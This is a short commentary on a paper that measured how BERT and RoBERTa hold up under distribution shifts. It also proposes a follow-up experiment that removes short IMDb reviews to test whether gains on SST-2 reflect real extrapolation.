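The paper predates most of the work that makes these items seem necessary, and it was designed to measure accuracy under realistic changes, not to prove extrapolation. Its results support the claim that BERT and RoBERTa lose less accuracy than older networks when reviews change in length or captions come from a new source, but they can't show whether the models had learned from a few similar training examples. RoBERTa's pre-training text also included news articles and web pages, so it had probably already been trained on some of the "new" kinds of text.

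The shift from IMDb to SST-2 would be a good test of the stronger claim, because BERT-base and the GloVe-based LSTM score almost the same on IMDb. The pattern to remove could be reviews under 50 words. Researchers would make one version of IMDb without these reviews and another with the same number of random reviews removed, then train both models several times on each version. If BERT kept its lead of nearly 8 points on SST-2 after fine-tuning without short reviews, it would have extrapolated to them by Tu and colleagues' definition.
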